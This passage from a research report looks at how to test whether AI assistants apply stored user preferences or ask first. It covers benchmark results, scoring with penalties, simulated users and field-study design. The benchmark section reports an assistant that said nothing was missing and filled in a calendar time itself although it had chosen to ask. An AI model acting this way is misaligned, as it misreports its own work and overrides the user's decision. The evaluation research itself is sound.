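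At the end, the researchers tested each user's 28 settings three times. The assistant had to name the setting it thought the user wanted, and then act on it. These are the averages for four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol:

| What the assistant had | Right setting | Right in both contexts, where work and personal life differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
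| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| A memory file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would give the right setting 45.2% of the time, so the three systems that search their memories barely helped. They look for stored text that resembles the user's latest message. A message about a dentist's appointment will probably retrieve earlier appointments, but not the remark about checking before sending a text. In a sample of 334 tests, these systems retrieved a usable preference only seven times. In the cases the researchers looked into, the systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it.

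The memory file did better because the assistant reads the whole file every time. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant applied a preference from one context in the other in 27% of cases, compared with 6% when it had no memory. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it at work, where the user wanted all tasks handled together.

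Even when told the correct setting, an assistant didn't always follow it. When an assistant correctly chose to ask for missing details one at a time, the scoring model rated its behaviour 4 or 5 out of 5 in only 61% of cases. When it correctly chose to ask for them all at once, the figure was 74%. In one case, a user wanted a calendar entry for dropping off some prints but hadn't decided when to arrive. The assistant chose the setting that required a question, but then said nothing was missing and filled in the time itself.

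MemPABench requires the assistant to name a setting whenever a decision comes up, which makes the choice easier because the assistant can't overlook the decision, as it might when booking a flight. The scores also don't reflect consequences, so asking for needless approval of a calendar entry counts the same as sending a message that the user wanted to check.

### What a good test needs

A test needs some cases where the assistant should ask, some where it should apply the preference, and some where it should set the preference aside without asking. They should come in matched groups, like the training cases proposed earlier, so that a model can't do well by recognising types of scenario. Li, Yao and Zheng wrote 35 pairs in which a change in the evidence changes the right action, but they used templates that follow the labelling rules. Pairs adapted from real requests would make it harder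 for a model to find the right action by recognising a pattern.

The scoring should include a penalty for each question and for each mistake, with the penalty for a mistake based on how much harm it does, as in the rule for when to ask. If the scoring only counted correct choices, booking the wrong refundable ticket would count the same as booking the wrong non-refundable one.

The test should also run long enough for some preferences to change. It should include false alarms, such as a user who mentions a pay rise but still wants cheap flights. Without them, an assistant could score well by abandoning old preferences after any piece of news.

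The Claude and MemPABench results show why a test should record what an assistant does after it chooses to apply a preference or ask about it, as well as the choice itself. The test should let the assistant ask, give it an answer and record which ticket it buys. An assistant that asks a sensible question and then ignores the reply shouldn't get credit for asking.

### A scoring example

Suppose a test has 100 requests, and the stored preference fits 80 of them. One assistant always asks and, since its users always answer correctly, makes no mistakes. Another never asks, applies the preference every time and makes 20 mistakes. A selective assistant asks 30 questions. It asks about 16 of the 20 requests where the preference doesn't fit and 14 of the 80 where it does, so it makes four mistakes. If each mistake costs 10 points, the total costs are:

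| Cost of a question | Always asks | Selective | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **20** | 46 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | **70** | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | **130** | 200 |
| 6 | 600 | 220 | **200** |

The assistant that always asks is best when the penalty for a question is below about 0.57 points, and the one that never asks is best when it is above about 5.3. Nobody knows the right penalty for every user, so a benchmark should include results for a range of penalties instead of a single score.

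The result also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the preference fails to fit only five requests in 100 in ordinary use, and the selective assistant asks about the same proportion of each kind of request as before. It then asks roughly 21 questions and makes one mistake. If each question carries a 3-point penalty, its total penalty is about 72 points, compared with 50 for the assistant that never asks. Designers relying on the test would have chosen the wrong assistant, because the test contained four times as many difficult cases as ordinary use. They can include extra difficult cases to measure them more precisely, but should then weight the results to match ordinary use.

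One serious mistake can also reverse the ranking. Suppose one of the selective assistant's four mistakes in the original test was buying a non-refundable ticket, and that this mistake counts for 300 points. With questions at 1 point each, the assistant's total would rise from 70 to 360, and always asking would become the best policy with a total of 100.

### What simulated users can show

MemPABench put the same four simulated users through the same four months with many combinations of model and memory. A real person couldn't repeat those months, and their preferences would change between runs. Researchers also know what a simulated user prefers, so they can tell when the assistant gets it wrong.

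But simulated users tend to be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier, and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in as many as 77.8% with a simulated customer. A person might open by saying they need help with a return, while a simulator would add a full name, an email address and an order number. This matters especially in a test of asking, because the assistant has nothing to ask a user who volunteers every detail.

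The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded on 67% of shop tasks with one simulated customer and 76% with another. On a smaller set of tasks with real American users, it succeeded 51% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one fluent, polite simulated user would not reveal that gap.

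*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result for simulators. Its simulators, which had profiles of people's backgrounds and writing styles, rated assistants on maths tutoring and document writing. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is probably good enough to narrow a long list of assistants. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest comparing many agents with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

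Simulation can't measure how much a question bothers real people, because the designer decides how patient the simulated user is. Designers should also avoid testing an assistant with the simulator it trained on. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes role-playing models as predictable and cooperative, and an assistant could learn habits that work only with such users.

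### Whose answer counts as right

A test also needs labels for what the assistant should have done, and language models are a poor source of them. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that models marked 20–40% more facts about a user as relevant to a new request than people did. A test that used those models' labels would count some responses as correct even though they applied preferences people would consider irrelevant.

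Other people are better judges than models, but they still have to guess. The people in that study were judging facts about strangers, and their agreement on whether a conversation supported a fact was low (kappa 0.31). Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* that when outsiders rate a transcript for several qualities, such as trust and satisfaction, many of their ratings merge into one general impression. An outsider who likes an assistant's manner may therefore also approve of its questions. MemPABench has no person to consult, and its researchers chose 25 of the 112 settings themselves, mostly because the television scripts didn't settle them.

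The best judge of whether an assistant should have applied a preference or asked again is the person who stated it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers based on their own queries and memories. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and they liked heavier personalisation less. Automatic evaluators favoured the memory-based answers more often than the users did. A model trained on these people's judgments correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people it hadn't seen, which is well above chance but still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

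### When reasonable people disagree

Yoon and colleagues left out disputed cases, including unusual formatting styles that some labellers found readable and others thought unsuitable for formal writing. A test of whether an assistant asks when it should needs cases like these, along with a record of the disagreement, which a majority-vote label would hide.

It would be better to keep each person's answer as a separate case than to label them all with the majority answer. Suppose ten people have all told an assistant to book the cheapest flight. For a 9 a.m. meeting, six still want it and four want to fly the evening before. Under a majority label, applying the preference would be correct and asking would be needless. But if a mistake loses 10 points and a question loses 1, applying the preference to all ten loses 40 points and asking them all loses 10. If the ticket is refundable and a mistake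 loses only 2 points, applying loses 8, so the same split slightly favors applying.

People sometimes disagree only because they answered carelessly or the case was vague. Researchers can check for this by giving the same people the case again a week later. If people contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other, the case needs more detail, or the choice doesn't matter much to anyone.

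Two travellers may also want the same flight but disagree about whether the assistant should ask before booking it. One wants to approve every purchase, and the other finds that maddening. Neither "apply" nor "ask" can be the right label for both, so the test has to let the assistant learn something about each of them first.

### What a field study would measure

A field study could give a few hundred people an assistant that handles their own requests for several months, and randomly vary how readily it asks before applying a stored preference. The study would need to be fairly large because only requests that the stored preference doesn't fit are informative. If 200 people each make two relevant requests a week for twelve weeks, they make 4,800 requests. If the stored preference doesn't fit 5% of them, the study has 240 informative cases, or 120 for each of two versions of the assistant.

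Before each question, the assistant would record what it would do without asking. The researchers could then see how often the answer changed the plan. When the assistant is 80% sure of its plan, about one answer in five should change it. If only one in fifty does, the assistant is less confident than it should be and is probably asking too often.

Mistakes are harder to find when the assistant didn't ask, because users may never learn what other options they had. The researchers could borrow from the phone permission study, which asked people about one recent action a day. They would show the user the evening flight alongside the one the assistant booked and ask which the user would have wanted, ideally while the user could still change the booking.

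To estimate how much questions burden people, the researchers could measure how long people take to answer, whether they start replying "whatever you think", and whether they hand over fewer tasks. They could also have people use each version of the assistant for a month and then choose which to keep. Choosing the version that asks more would be better evidence that its questions are worth answering than a rating on a five-point scale.

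Serious mistakes will probably be too rare to measure in a study of this size, and letting them happen would be unethical. Researchers would have to stage them, using a realistic booking page that takes no real payment. The daily survey may also change what people want, since those who keep seeing the flights they missed may start to care more about them. Some participants should get the survey only at the end, so that researchers can measure this effect.
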